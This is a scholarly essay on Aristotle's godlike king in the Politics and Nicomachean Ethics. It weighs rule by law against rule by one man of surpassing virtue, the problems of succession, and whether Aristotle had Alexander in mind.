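Aristotle may report an argument without rejecting it. He says for himself in chapter 15 that law lacks passion and that every human soul has it, and in chapter 17 he accepts the conclusion about equals. But he never says for himself that law is pure intelligence, and he would have trouble doing so after admitting in chapter 10 that laws can be partisan. Although a law has no desires, the men who wrote it did. The argument therefore works much better for the best laws, which the debate's opening question assumes, than for the laws of an ordinary city.

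The defenders of law then answer their opponents' comparison with the doctor. They agree that a sick man does better to call a doctor than to treat himself from a book. But a doctor has no reason to give bad treatment out of friendship, since he earns his fee by curing the patient, while officials do many things out of spite or to win favour. If a patient suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor, he would prefer the book. The original comparison assumed that the doctor was both skilled and honest, and the reply shows that the patient's confidence depends on honesty as much as on skill.

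They add that sick doctors call in other doctors, and trainers in training use other trainers, because people do not judge truly about their own affairs when their feelings are involved. Anyone seeking justice therefore seeks something neutral, and the law is neutral. This is a stronger objection to an absolute king than the one about bribery, because it applies however skilled and honest he is. Even the best doctor in the city has good reason to consult another when sick, and an absolute king is always a party to disputes about his own power.

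Finally, the defenders of law distinguish written law from custom. They say that customary laws have more authority and deal with weightier matters, and that a man may be a safer ruler than written law but not safer than custom. They do not explain why, but they may be thinking that custom has no single author whose interests could have shaped it, or that it has had longer to show its faults. The distinction weakens the original case for the best man, because his supporters complained only about written rules.

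### One judge or many

When the law cannot decide, Aristotle first considers leaving the decision to the citizens together. Cities already did this when their assemblies met to deliberate and judge, and their decisions concerned particular cases. Any one member may well be a worse judge than the best man, but Aristotle answers with the shared feast from chapter 11 and adds a new argument about corruption. Just as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one, many people are harder to corrupt than one. One man's judgement goes wrong when anger or another passion overcomes him, but it is difficult for everyone to become angry and make a mistake at the same time (1286a31–35).

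This depends on whether people lose their tempers independently. Suppose that each of three judges is too angry to think clearly on one occasion in ten. If their moods are independent, at least two of them will be angry together in 2.8 percent of cases, so a majority is much safer than one judge. If the same speech angers all three, the figure is 10 percent and the extra judges add nothing. Crowds often do get angry together. Thucydides reports that in 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill all the men of Mytilene, and reconsidered the next day.

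Aristotle relies on a particular kind of crowd, made up of free men who do nothing against the law except where it necessarily leaves gaps. If that is too much to expect of a large number, he supposes only that a majority are good men, and asks whether they or one good ruler would be harder to corrupt. He considers the objection that a group, unlike one man, can split into factions, and replies that the group's members are as good in character as the one man. This reply excludes factions that come from greed, but it answers the objection only in part, since good men can disagree about what the common good requires.

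Aristotle concludes that aristocracy is better for cities than kingship, whether or not the ruler has armed force, provided a city can find several men equal in virtue (1286b3–7). This condition matters for the rest of the discussion because the godlike man by definition has no equals.

Aristotle also gives a short history of constitutions. Cities had kings at first because they were small and had few outstanding men, and because people made kings of their benefactors. When many men of equal merit appeared, they rejected one man's rule and set up a shared constitution. Then the rulers grew worse and enriched themselves from public funds. Honour came to depend on wealth, which produced oligarchies. These turned into tyrannies and then democracies, because the rulers' greed kept reducing their number and strengthening the common people. Now that cities are larger, Aristotle says, it may no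 longer be easy to establish any constitution except democracy.

This history helps explain why Aristotle thinks kingship belongs mainly to the past. But it also counts against the comparison with water, because the group of good men that replaced the kings still became corrupt.

In chapter 16, the opponents of kingship continue to argue that many people should decide rather than one. One man cannot easily oversee many things, so he will have to appoint subordinates. They ask what difference it makes whether the city has these officials from the beginning or the king chooses them. If a good man should rule because he is better, two good men are better still, and even Agamemnon prayed for ten counsellors like the wise old Nestor. The opponents accept that human beings have to decide the details that no law can cover, but say that many should decide them. They argue that anyone whom the law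 has trained judges well, and that it would be strange if a man with two eyes, two ears, two hands and two feet could see, hear and act better than many people with many.

It matters whether the king or the law appoints subordinate officials. The king's appointees obey him and he can dismiss them when he likes, whereas officials appointed by law can refuse him. The argument that a king needs many eyes and ears shows only that he needs many people to tell him what is happening. He could listen to all of them and still decide alone.

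The opponents have one more argument to close this gap. Kings already use other people as their eyes, ears, hands and feet, and they choose friends of themselves and their government, since nobody else would reliably do what they want. But a friend is someone equal and alike, so a king who thinks that his friends should help him rule thinks that his equals should rule as he does (1287b29–35). This argument has force against a king who governs through men of his own standing, but it depends on a demanding idea of friendship. A king might employ people who were loyal to him and agreed with his aims without thinking them his equals.

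### Heirs and bodyguards

Even if kingship is best, Aristotle sees a problem with succession. If the king's children succeed him and turn out to be no better than anyone else, the city will suffer (1286b22–27). A defender of kingship will reply that a good king will not leave the throne to his children, although he could. Aristotle finds this hard to believe because, he says, it would take a greater virtue than human nature allows.

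Aristotle's doubt that a king would pass over his sons is hard to apply to a king whom he has just compared to a god. An ordinary good king would probably favour his sons, but the godlike man might have the very virtue that Aristotle thinks is needed to pass them over. If he did, the city would need to find another man beyond comparison with everyone else, or go back to taking turns at ruling. But citizens learn to rule by taking turns, and after a long reign few of them would have had any practice.

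Aristotle also considers how strong a king's guard should be. A king needs force to deal with people who refuse to obey, and even one who never breaks the law needs it to uphold the law. Aristotle thinks the answer is fairly easy for a king under law. The guard should be stronger than any individual or small group but weaker than the people as a whole. The ancients followed this principle when they gave guards to an elected dictator or a tyrant, and when Dionysius asked the Syracusans for guards, someone advised them to give him a force of that size.

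Aristotle does not say how large an absolute king's guard should be. The limit he recommends would suit the godlike man, who rules willing subjects and should seldom need to use force. But it would also leave the people able to remove him, so their obedience would depend on their still thinking him superior. A larger guard would make him safer but leave the people no remedy if he, or their opinion of him, changed. The Syracusans had reason to consider the size of the guard for Dionysius, whom Aristotle elsewhere counts among the tyrants.

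### The verdict (1287b36–1288a32)

Aristotle answers the debate by saying that the objections to kings may hold for some people and not for others. By nature, some populations are suited to the rule of a master, others to a king and others to political rule, and each arrangement is just and beneficial for the people it suits. No population is suited to tyranny or the other deviant constitutions, because they are contrary to nature.

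Aristotle agrees with the opponents that, among people who are alike and equal, it is neither beneficial nor just for one man to have authority over all the others. This holds whether the ruler governs by laws or acts as the law himself, and whether he is a good man ruling good men or a bad man ruling bad ones. Even if he is better than they are, he should not rule unless he is better in a particular way.

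Aristotle then describes which peoples suit which constitutions. A people fit for kingship naturally produces a family of outstanding virtue for political leadership. A people fit for aristocracy can accept, as free people, the rule of men whose virtue makes them good leaders. A people fit for polity contains many men of military ability, who can rule and obey in turn under a law that gives offices to the well-off according to merit.

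Aristotle makes an exception when a whole family, or one individual, has so much virtue that it exceeds that of all the rest. It is then just for that family to be royal and have authority over everything, or for that individual to be king. He gives two reasons. First, the founders of aristocracies, oligarchies and democracies all gave power on the basis of some kind of superiority, so they cannot object in principle to superiority as a claim. Second, he had already rejected both removing such a man and making him take turns at ruling in chapter 13, so the man must have authority permanently.

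The first of these grounds is a good reply to an oligarch. Someone who thinks the richest should rule because of their wealth has no principled reason to reject a man for being far more virtuous. It is less effective against a democrat, who can say that free birth gives every citizen a share in rule and that nobody can be more free-born than the rest. Aristotle has other arguments against that view, but none of them comes from the founders' practice.

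Aristotle also words the standard in this verdict slightly differently than in chapter 13. There, the virtue of all the others was not comparable with this man's, while here his virtue exceeds that of all the others. Taken alone, the second phrase could describe a man whose virtue barely exceeded everyone else's combined. Buekenhout thinks that both chapters describe the same king, because chapter 17 twice refers back to chapter 13 and uses the same terms for his superiority, and this seems right. He also reports Richard Mulgan's observation that the standard is relative to the subjects, so a king of less virtuous people needs less virtue. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a god, since a fairly ordinary good man could then qualify if his subjects were bad enough.

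### The part and the whole

Aristotle makes a short remark about parts and wholes to support the claim that such a man should never have to take turns ruling (1288a26–29). In Buekenhout's version, it is not natural "for the part to be preeminent over the whole", but "this" is the result when someone is so greatly superior.

The word "this" is ambiguous. It could mean that a part has surpassed the whole, which does not normally happen, or that the superior man stands to the others as a whole stands to a part. Jowett translates the sentence in the second way, which provides a neat argument, since it would then be unnatural for the others, as the part, to rule over him. But the first reading is closer to the Greek, which does not say outright that the man is like a whole. On that reading, citizens ordinarily take turns ruling because no one of them surpasses the city, and this reason no longer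 applies once somebody does.

The first reading leads to a puzzle about how anyone could surpass a whole to which he belongs. Let *a* be the man's virtue and *r* the virtue of all the other citizens together. He surpasses the others if

a > r

The whole city, however, includes him. To surpass the whole, he would need

a > a + r

This is impossible unless *r* is less than zero, meaning that the others made the city's decisions worse by taking part. Aristotle might accept that about some populations, but hardly about the best city, whose citizens are good men. He could deny that virtue adds up in this way, and probably would if the man's virtue has no common measure with theirs. Or he could fall back on his claim in chapter 13 that people could no longer regard such a man as part of the city. In that case the man is not a part that surpasses its whole, and nothing unnatural has occurred, but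 chapter 17 should not have mentioned parts at all.

The remark that it is not natural for such a man to surpass the whole raises another difficulty, because in chapter 13 it seemed natural for everyone to obey him, and chapter 17 mentions peoples who naturally produce a royal family. Buekenhout infers from the remark that Aristotle does not think such a ruler could exist in reality. This may be too strong. If the natural is what happens always or for the most part, something contrary to nature can still happen occasionally. The remark supports the view that the godlike man would be very rare, and that obeying him would be the natural response to an event outside the usual course of nature.

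### Which objections survive

The verdict answers the objections that assume the king and his subjects are equals. If nobody is the king's equal, justice does not require him to take turns ruling, and the preference for aristocracy does not apply, since it depended on finding several men of equal virtue. The argument from friends also fails because, as Buekenhout points out, friendship as Aristotle understands it seems impossible when one party is so far superior. The godlike man would therefore have no friends he had to recognise as equals.

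But a king without equals still has to govern through other people. However good his judgement, he depends on officials to inform him and carry out his orders, and they are as likely as anyone to act from spite or favour. The objection that one man cannot oversee everything therefore remains, and his superiority makes it worse in one respect, because the more he surpasses his officials, the more the quality of his government depends on men much worse than he is.

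The argument about passion is harder to assess. In Aristotle's ethics, a fully virtuous man's desires agree with his reason, so a man of surpassing virtue might have nothing of the beast in him. The defenders of law had said that anger corrupts even the best rulers. Aristotle never replies that the godlike man is an exception, though his verdict seems to require it. Even if the man is an exception, the citizens would have to recognise this in someone more virtuous than themselves. They would also have to be confident that his virtue would last, because Aristotle would make him king permanently on the basis of his present character.

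Succession is the largest gap. Aristotle allows for a whole family of superior virtue, which Buekenhout thinks refers mainly to power passing from father to son, although it could also mean brothers ruling together. If every generation were superior, the objection about heirs would disappear, but Aristotle gives no reason to expect this. In Book I, he says that nature intends good men to have good children but often cannot manage it. In the *Rhetoric*, he compares families to crops that yield well for a time and then decline, and mentions that the descendants of Pericles and Socrates turned out dull. A family could therefore keep the throne after losing the virtue that justified its rule.

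Aristotle seems to have known this, since in Book V, where he discusses how constitutions survive, he says that kings last longer when they have less power. His example is Theopompus, a king of Sparta who gave up some of his authority to a new board of magistrates. When his wife asked whether he was ashamed to leave his sons a smaller kingdom than he had inherited, he answered that it would last longer. Buekenhout notes that Aristotle considers only moderate kingships like this one when he explains how to preserve kingship, and quotes Keyt's question whether absolute kingship must then be short-lived. Aristotle does not answer that question, but he does say in Book V that a king whose subjects no longer want him immediately ceases to be a king, and that someone who rules them against their will is a tyrant. This gives the people a test for when a kingship has ended, though no procedure for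 applying it.

A kingship could also end because the king had governed well. At the close of Book III, Aristotle says that almost the same education and habits make a man good and make him fit to be a king (1288a39–b2). A king who serves the purpose of the city will try to give his people that education. If he succeeds with enough of them, they will be his equals, and by the rule for equals in chapter 17 it will no longer be just for him to rule them alone. In the history Aristotle gives in chapter 15, men of equal merit appeared and would no longer put up with a king. He does not say whether the godlike man would foresee this or step down when it happened.

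## Aristotle's other passages on superhuman virtue

When Aristotle discusses the godlike man in Book III of the *Politics*, he mostly considers what the other citizens owe him and says little about what the man himself would be like. He returns to such a man twice in Book VII, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes several qualities that a man in this position would need.

### Virtue and the capacity to act (1325b10–14)

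In the first of these passages, in VII.3, Aristotle discusses a dispute about whether a good man should go into politics. Some people thought that a free man lives best by keeping out of office. Others thought that the best life is a statesman's, because a man who does nothing cannot do well. Aristotle considers how someone might extend the second view to argue that, if happiness consists in noble actions and supreme power lets a man perform the most of them, everyone ought to take all the power he can and leave none to his neighbour, or even to his father or son.

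Aristotle replies that this could be true only if robbers attained the highest good. A ruler's actions cannot be noble unless he surpasses his subjects as a father surpasses his children or a master his slaves. Anyone who seizes power over his equals loses more virtue than any later success can restore. But if someone else is superior in virtue and in the capacity to do the best actions, it is noble to follow him and just to obey him. Aristotle adds that such a person needs the capacity as well as the virtue, or he will not be able to act.

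In this passage, the duty falls on the followers. Aristotle does not say the superior man may take power if they refuse him. His reply to the ambitious man also suggests a reason for caution, since someone who overestimated his superiority and seized power would be one of the robbers.

Buekenhout takes the capacity in VII.3 to be practical wisdom, as he does in III.13. He also reports Richard Kraut's view that it is simply the ability to get things done. Kraut compares V.9, where Aristotle lists loyalty, ability and virtue as separate qualifications for high office. Aristotle says there that a city should choose a general more for his skill than for his virtue, because military skill is rarer, but should do the opposite when choosing a treasurer. Kraut's reading seems to fit VII.3 better. Aristotle warns in that passage that virtue without the capacity is not enough, and the warning would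 be unnecessary if the capacity were practical wisdom, because he thinks nobody can be fully virtuous without practical wisdom.

### Practical wisdom and cleverness

He argues for that connection in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness. Cleverness is the capacity to hit whatever target a person has set himself. It deserves praise if the target is noble, but it is mere ruthlessness if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires the right target, which comes from virtue. The argument in VI.12 runs as follows:

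1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about the goal, of the form "since what is best is such and such".
2. Only a good person sees correctly what is best, because wickedness distorts people's view of it.
3. A wicked person therefore reasons from a false starting point, however well he reasons from there.
4. So nobody can have practical wisdom without being good.

In the next chapter of Book 6, Aristotle argues that goodness also requires practical wisdom. People can be brave or just by nature from birth, and even children and wild animals have natural dispositions of this kind. But without understanding, these dispositions do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight falls heavily. Natural virtue becomes virtue in the strict sense only when practical wisdom guides it. A man may have one natural virtue and lack another, but anyone with practical wisdom has all the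 virtues of character. The godlike man therefore could not be a brilliant but cruel administrator, or a just man with no judgement. The comparison with the blind body suggests that a man with enormous natural gifts but no practical wisdom would be more dangerous than an ordinary man.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. A wicked man might know what good people aim at, and work out how to achieve it, without wanting it himself. Aristotle could answer that such a man lacks practical wisdom, because practical wisdom directs action and this man's knowledge does not direct his. That answer preserves the definition, but it leaves the citizens with a problem, because a clever man could do much of what a wise one would do for as long as it suited him. Aristotle concedes that people can do just actions without being just, for example because the law requires it. In Book V of the *Politics*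 he even advises a tyrant who wants to stay in power to play the part of a king.

In V.9, Aristotle asks why an able and loyal official also needs virtue. He answers that the official might lack self-control. People often neglect their own interests even when they know and care about them, so they may neglect the public's interests in the same way.

### Heroes, beasts and gods

Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* begins with three states of character to avoid: vice, lack of self-control, and bestiality. The opposites of the first two are virtue and self-control. Aristotle says bestiality is rare and occurs mainly among non-Greeks, though disease and deformity can also produce it. Its opposite is superhuman virtue, which he calls "a heroic and divine kind of virtue".

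Aristotle's example of heroic virtue is Hector, the Trojan warrior in Homer's *Iliad*, whose father Priam said that he seemed the child of a god and not of a mortal man. In one English version of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Priam is praising Hector's "surpassing valor", but the Greek means only that Hector was exceptionally good. Hector is a strange model for a ruler because, though courageous, he rejects sound advice to bring his army back inside the walls of Troy, and many of his men die as a result. Aristotle adds only that people with this virtue are rare, and that the Spartans call a man they greatly admire "godlike". Vander Waerdt identifies heroic virtue with the virtue of the king in the *Politics*, but Aristotle never says that they are the same.

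The chapter is also ambiguous about how heroic virtue differs from ordinary virtue. Aristotle repeats a saying that men become gods through an excess of virtue, which suggests that they have more of the same virtue that good people have. But he also says that a god has no virtue, just as a beast has no vice, because a god's state is higher than virtue.

The same ambiguity affects the claim in III.13 that the godlike man's virtue is "not comparable" with other people's. Buekenhout, following Keyt, explains the term with Aristotle's example of sharpness. Two musical notes are comparable in sharpness, but a note is not comparable with a pen or the taste of wine, because "sharp" means something different in each case. If the godlike man's virtue differed from other people's in this way, that alone would not make it better, any more than a sharp note is better than a sharp pen. Heroic virtue would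 be better, since Aristotle places it above human virtue. But the godlike man's claim to rule rests on his virtue, and a being above virtue would need some other claim. Aristotle may avoid this problem by saying only that the man is *like* a god, which allows his virtue to be human but extreme.

Gods and beasts also appear together in Book I of the *Politics*, where Aristotle argues that human beings are political animals by nature because they alone have speech, which lets them share a sense of what is just and unjust. Someone who cannot live in a community, or who is self-sufficient and so does not need one, "must be either a beast or a god" and is no part of a city (1253a27–29). In III.13, people can likewise no longer regard the godlike man as part of the city, but the reasons differ. The god of Book I is outside the city because he does not need other people, and nothing suggests that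 he would want to govern them, whereas the man in Book III lives among people who would benefit from his rule.

Book I also gives a reason to be careful about placing anyone outside the law. Aristotle says there that human beings are the best of animals when perfected and the worst when separated from law and justice. They are born with weapons meant for wisdom and virtue, but can use them for the opposite ends. The godlike man needs no law because he is a law himself, but a city that mistook a lawless, beastlike man for him would remove every restraint from the most dangerous kind of man.

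### The king who needs nothing

Aristotle returns to self-sufficiency in *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.10, where he ranks kingship first among the constitutions. He says that nobody is a real king unless he is self-sufficient and surpasses his subjects in all good things. Such a man needs nothing more, so he will look to his subjects' interests instead of his own. Aristotle compares a king's care for his subjects with a father's care for his sons, and says that this is why Homer calls Zeus "father".

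The argument explains why kingship is better than tyranny but, as Lockwood (2006) observes in *The Best Regime of Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, not why it is better than aristocracy, whose rulers also serve the common good. Aristotle adds that tyranny is more obviously the worst constitution, and that the worst must be the opposite of the best, but this would hardly persuade someone who thought aristocracy was best. Lockwood therefore looks for a further standard in the rest of the *Ethics* and finds it in virtue, since Aristotle judges constitutions by how well they make their citizens good. Lockwood also notes that Aristotle uses kings as a model for a well-ordered soul. Once people have finished deliberating, the part of the soul that decides acts like Homer's kings, who announced their decisions to the people. Lockwood accepts that this does not by itself make kingship the best way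 to govern a city.

Some nineteenth-century commentators dismissed Aristotle's discussion of constitutions in VIII.10 as early work that he later revised in the *Politics*. Even if it represents his settled view, it is doubtful that a man who needs nothing will therefore help others. He has no need to rob his subjects, but he may still want to. Aristotle says in Book II of the *Politics* that the greatest crimes come from excessive desires, and that nobody becomes a tyrant to escape the cold. A being without needs may also take no interest in others. In VII.3, soon after the lines about obeying a superior man, Aristotle says that god and the universe are perfect although they do nothing beyond their own internal activity.

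Aristotle offers a better explanation in V.10, where he says that a tyrant aims at pleasure and a king at what is noble. A king with this aim would have a reason to benefit his subjects even if he got nothing from them. His independence would protect him from some temptations, but his concern for others would have to come from his virtue.

### Superiority that everyone can see (1332b16–27)

In VII.14, Aristotle asks whether the same people should always rule in the best city or whether the citizens should take turns, because their education will depend on the answer. If some people differed from the rest as much as gods and heroes are thought to differ from human beings, he says, it would clearly be better for them to rule permanently. They would have to be far superior first in body and then in soul, so that their superiority was "indisputable and evident to the ruled".

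The mention of the body is surprising, since Aristotle rejected height as a claim to office in III.12. He may treat a great body as evidence of superiority rather than as a reason for obedience. In Book I, he says that if some men's bodies surpassed others' as much as statues of the gods do, everyone would agree that the inferior should serve them. He adds that a difference in soul ought to count for even more, but that the beauty of the soul is harder to see. He admits that the body is an unreliable guide, because men with slaves' bodies often have free men's souls, and the reverse, so a man with a supremely good soul might look like anybody else.

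Citizens can also learn about one another's characters from experience. Aristotle says in VII.4 that they have to know each other to give out offices by merit, which is one reason he wants the city to be small. This might show them which of their neighbours was honest. It is less clear that they could recognise someone whose practical wisdom was far beyond their own, since he might often choose a course whose advantages they could not see.

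It is also unclear whether a superior man whom nobody recognised would still have a right to rule. In III.13 Aristotle bases the man's claim on his virtue, which does not depend on other people's opinion of it. On that account, the citizens would wrong him by treating him as an equal, even in good faith. In VII.14 Aristotle considers which arrangement would be better, and recognition clearly matters to that. He warns that an unjust government cannot last, because everyone else in the country will join its subjects in wanting a revolution, and the rulers can never be numerous enough to defeat them all. Subjects who could not see their king's superiority would have the same grievance as his actual equals.

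Aristotle then says that such superiority is not easy to find. Jowett translates this as "unattainable", which is too strong. Scylax, a seafarer who explored the Indus for the Persian king Darius, reported kings in India who surpassed their subjects in this way, but Aristotle says this is not so among the people he is discussing. Because such superiority is so hard to find, he concludes that all the citizens must take turns ruling and being ruled.

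Rulers should still be better than the people they rule, so Aristotle relies on age, a natural difference found in every city. Older citizens govern and younger ones obey. Nobody resents obeying when he is young, especially if he will govern when he reaches the right age. Age is a much smaller advantage than a god's superiority, but everyone can see it and every citizen who lives long enough will have it.

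Aristotle could have imagined a godlike king for his best city, since he allows himself in VII.4 to assume many ideal conditions, as long as none is impossible. But he says in VII.13 that a lawgiver has to hope for the goods that fortune controls, whereas the virtue of the citizens comes from knowledge and choice. A lawgiver can plan an education that makes many people good, but he can only hope that a man like a god will be born.

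### One figure or several?

Buekenhout argues that all these passages describe the same kind of ruler. He counts five, because III.13 contains two.

| Passage | How the man is superior | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| III.13 | His virtue and political capacity are not comparable with other people's | All should gladly obey him as king for life |
| III.17 | His virtue exceeds that of all the others | All should obey him permanently |
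| VII.3 | He is superior in virtue and the capacity to do the best actions | It is noble to follow him and just to obey him |
| VII.14 | He surpasses the others as gods and heroes do, in body and soul | It is better for him always to rule |

Eckart Schütrumpf separates VII.3 from the rest because the man there is only "superior", not superior beyond comparison. If he is right, a city might owe obedience to any man who was somewhat better and more capable than the others. Buekenhout replies that VII.3 mentions virtue and capacity together, as III.13 does, and uses the same words about obeying such a man. He also says that Aristotle never elsewhere tells people to obey someone who is merely superior. This last point is weak, because VII.3 could be the one place where he does. The best evidence for Buekenhout's view is the argument immediately before the disputed lines, where Aristotle requires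 a ruler to surpass his subjects as a father surpasses his children, which is more than a slight advantage.

Kraut instead separates VII.14 from the passages in Book III. He describes its rulers as "beyond utopia" because their subjects would be well-educated and virtuous men, whereas the subjects in Book III need not be. To surpass virtuous subjects as a god would, a ruler would need even more virtue than the man in III.13. Buekenhout grants that this is plausible and that only VII.14 mentions superiority of body, but he thinks the comparison with gods and the shared vocabulary matter more. The second passage in III.13 also concerns the best constitution, so Kraut's contrast does not apply to it.

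Mulgan's view that the standard is relative to the subjects removes much of this disagreement. All the passages could then describe the same relation between a ruler and his people, and a man might qualify in an ordinary city but still have to take turns ruling in the best one.

### Why kings no longer arise

Aristotle thinks that Greek cities began under kings because they grew out of households, which the eldest man ruled. He writes in Book I that people say the gods have a king because people themselves live, or once lived, under kings, and they imagine the gods' way of life to be like their own. This weakens the comparison with Zeus in III.13, at least as evidence that kingship is natural, since by Aristotle's own account people modeled Zeus's kingship on their own kings.

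In V.10, Aristotle says that kingships no longer arise, and that the one-man governments that do appear are more often tyrannies. Many people are now alike, and nobody is outstanding enough to match the greatness and dignity of the office, so people will not willingly accept a king, as kingship requires. They regard anyone who gains such power by force or deceit as a tyrant. Aristotle gives the same reason in the history in III.15.

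Aristotle doesn't say in either passage that the best men had become worse. If Mulgan is right that the standard is relative, kings could disappear simply because everyone else had improved, and a man who would once have been a king might now be one good magistrate among several. Aristotle also thought a city could run well without anyone in overall charge. In the *Movement of Animals*, which Buekenhout quotes, he compares an animal's body to a well-governed city. Once such a city has established order, it needs no separate monarch to oversee each task, because the citizens do their own work out of habit.

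## Was the godlike individual Alexander the Great?

Aristotle thought nobody in his own day was outstanding enough to be king. Yet he had taught Alexander of Macedon, who conquered the Persian empire before he was thirty and seems to have sought divine honours towards the end of his life. Many readers have therefore taken the godlike man to be a portrait of him. If they are right, the end of Book III may reflect Aristotle's career more than his theory of justice.

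### Aristotle at the Macedonian court

Aristotle's father, Nicomachus, was apparently both doctor and friend to King Amyntas III. Amyntas's son Philip II destroyed Aristotle's home town, Stagira, and ancient biographers credit Aristotle with getting it rebuilt. In 343 Philip summoned him to teach Alexander, who was about thirteen. The lessons seem to have ended around 340, but Aristotle stayed in or near the capital, Pella, for several more years.

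Macedon took control of Greece in these years. Poddighe (2025), in *Changing the Greek World*, sets out the chronology. Philip defeated the Greek allies at Chaeronea in 338 and in 337 organised most of the cities into the League of Corinth, which he led. Alexander became king after Philip's assassination in 336. Aristotle returned to Athens at the end of 335 or early in 334, while Alexander was preparing to invade Asia. When Alexander died in 323, the Athenians turned against Macedon and its friends. Aristotle faced a charge of impiety, withdrew to Chalcis and died there the next year.

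Aristotle's closest Macedonian friend may have been Antipater, the general who governed Macedon in Alexander's absence. Aristotle named Antipater as executor in his will, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserves. Aristotle's nephew Callisthenes went to Asia with Alexander, but fell out with him and died as his prisoner or on his orders.

Later writers played up Aristotle's connection with Alexander. Plutarch wrote that Philip had sent for Aristotle as the most famous philosopher of the time, which he was not yet. Buekenhout notes that two early writers on Alexander's education, Onesicritus and Marsyas of Pella, do not mention Aristotle as his tutor. Their silence proves little, because only fragments of their work survive. Even scholars who doubt that Aristotle was the main tutor accept that he taught Alexander. But Aristotle never mentions Alexander in his surviving works,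 so we have to infer his opinion of him from reports of lost writings or from passages that do not name him.

### *On Kingship*

Ancient lists of Aristotle's works include a treatise in one book called *On Kingship*. It is lost, but several later authors mention it or may draw on it. According to the *Vita Marciana*, an anonymous biography from late antiquity, Aristotle wrote it to teach Alexander how to rule, and it impressed Alexander so much that whenever he had helped nobody, he would say, "Today I was no king, for I did good to no one."

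The story is probably borrowed. The Roman biographer Suetonius told a similar one about the emperor Titus, and Themistius, a Greek orator of the fourth century AD, gave Titus almost the same words. The advice behind the story is more believable because it was ordinary. Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric, had already urged Philip to be a benefactor of the Greeks, and two of the Ptolemies who later ruled Egypt took "Benefactor" as a title. Aristotle could have told Alexander to do good to his subjects without thinking him godlike.

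Themistius also reports that Aristotle corrected Plato on philosopher-kings, saying that a king does not need to philosophise but should listen to true philosophers. Many editors assign the remark to *On Kingship*, but Buekenhout points out that others leave it among the fragments that belong to no known book. If it is genuine, Aristotle was thinking of a king who needed help. The godlike man could do without philosophy, since practical wisdom is a different accomplishment. It is harder to see why he should take advice from people whose political capacity does not compare with his own.

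According to Plutarch, Aristotle told Alexander to be a leader to the Greeks, caring for them as friends and kinsmen, and a master to the barbarians, treating them like animals or plants. Plutarch praises Alexander for ignoring this advice, which he thought would have filled Alexander's reign with wars and banishments. The geographer Strabo gives a milder version, in which unnamed advisers recommend treating Greeks as friends and barbarians as enemies, so Plutarch may have added the comparison to plants himself. The advice may come from *On Kingship* or from a second lost work addressed to Alexander, about colonies.

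Whichever work it came from, this advice counts against identifying Alexander with the godlike man. The word for "leader", *hegemon*, was the title that Philip and then Alexander held in the League of Corinth, whose member cities kept their own constitutions. If Aristotle advised Alexander only to lead the Greeks, he was advising him not to rule them as an absolute king.

*On Kingship* was probably an open letter of advice to Alexander. Philoponus, a commentator of the sixth century AD, grouped it with Aristotle's letters and said that Alexander had asked for it. Cicero, who had at hand what Aristotle and the historian Theopompus had written to Alexander, remarked that it was honourable to the writers and pleasing to Alexander. Some scholars have suspected that the chapters on kingship in Book III reuse material from the treatise, because they begin and end with the phrase "on kingship".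 But those chapters contain a long case against kings, which Aristotle would hardly have sent to one, and the evidence suggests that the treatise was more tactful. If the whole text turned up, it would show what Aristotle was willing to tell a king, which may not be what he told his students.

### The case for Alexander

The identification with Alexander is at least as old as Hegel's *Lectures on the History of Philosophy*, from the early nineteenth century. Hegel thought that Aristotle must have had Alexander in mind when he described a man above the law. He argued that Plato had cared about Dionysius of Syracuse only as a means of carrying out his plan for a state, whereas Aristotle had no such plan and set out to develop Alexander as an individual. Hegel saw the result in Alexander's self-certainty and independence of limited aims, and took Alexander's conquests as proof that speculative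 philosophy has practical uses.

This portrait makes Alexander sound like a man who might be a law to himself, but it is Hegel's, not Aristotle's. It also relies on the kind of story later writers liked to tell. Hegel quotes a letter in which Philip, just after Alexander's birth, thanks the gods that his son was born in Aristotle's time, though Aristotle was then about twenty-eight and still a member of Plato's school.

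Aristotle allows that there may be several men of surpassing virtue and mostly refers to them in the plural, but he switches to the singular at the words "like a god among human beings." In 1948 W. W. Tarn, a British historian of Alexander, inferred from this switch that Aristotle had one particular man in mind, and that this man could only be Alexander.

The switch has a simpler explanation. Aristotle opens the passage with "one person" and then adds the possibility of several, so he is returning to the singular he began with. "A god among men" was also a stock phrase. Homer used it of Hector in the line just before the one Aristotle quotes in his account of heroic virtue, and Isocrates used it to praise Evagoras, a king in Cyprus, before Alexander was born.

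Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, made a more ambitious case in an essay he published in German in 1933 and in English in 1937. Aristotle was writing about politics in Athens during Alexander's reign, and Kelsen asked whom he could have meant if not Philip or Alexander. Aristotle's remark that a whole family might have surpassing virtue would also suit a royal dynasty.

Kelsen then used the politics of the time to explain why Book III seems to recommend both kingship and shared government. He thought Aristotle's two ideals corresponded to two levels of the League of Corinth. The king of Macedon directed the cities' foreign and military policy, while the cities kept moderate constitutions at home. The League's treaty protected these constitutions against revolution by forbidding the confiscation of property, the cancellation of debts, the redistribution of land and the freeing of slaves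 for revolutionary purposes.

The historian Victor Ehrenberg replied in *Alexander and the Greeks* (1938). He argued that there was no evidence that Aristotle meant a Macedonian king, and no way of telling whether such a king would be Philip or Alexander. Aristotle also allowed for several superior men, and he discussed kings of cities and peoples but never of a larger political unit. Ehrenberg called Aristotle "blind to his period and the world surrounding him".

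Ehrenberg's main target was Werner Jaeger, who believed that Aristotle had provided a theory for Alexander's empire. Jaeger relied on a remark in Book VII that the Greeks could rule everyone if they had a single constitution. Ehrenberg treated Kelsen as an ally of Jaeger, and later scholars have mostly followed Ehrenberg. Poddighe shows that this was a mistake. Kelsen denied that Aristotle had ever planned a united Greece or a world empire, and insisted that Aristotle wrote for Greeks about cities. A widely used 1977 reprint made the mistake easy to repeat because it left out three of the four parts of Kelsen's essay.

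On Poddighe's reading, Kelsen's absolute king is a theoretical model that Aristotle, prompted by Macedonian power, constructed to think about how a king should deal with cities that would not give up governing themselves. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the claim that Aristotle was portraying Alexander, but it still does not fit the text very well. The godlike man appears among the citizens of a single city, who obey him in everything, whereas the leader of the League left each city's government in place and commanded from outside.

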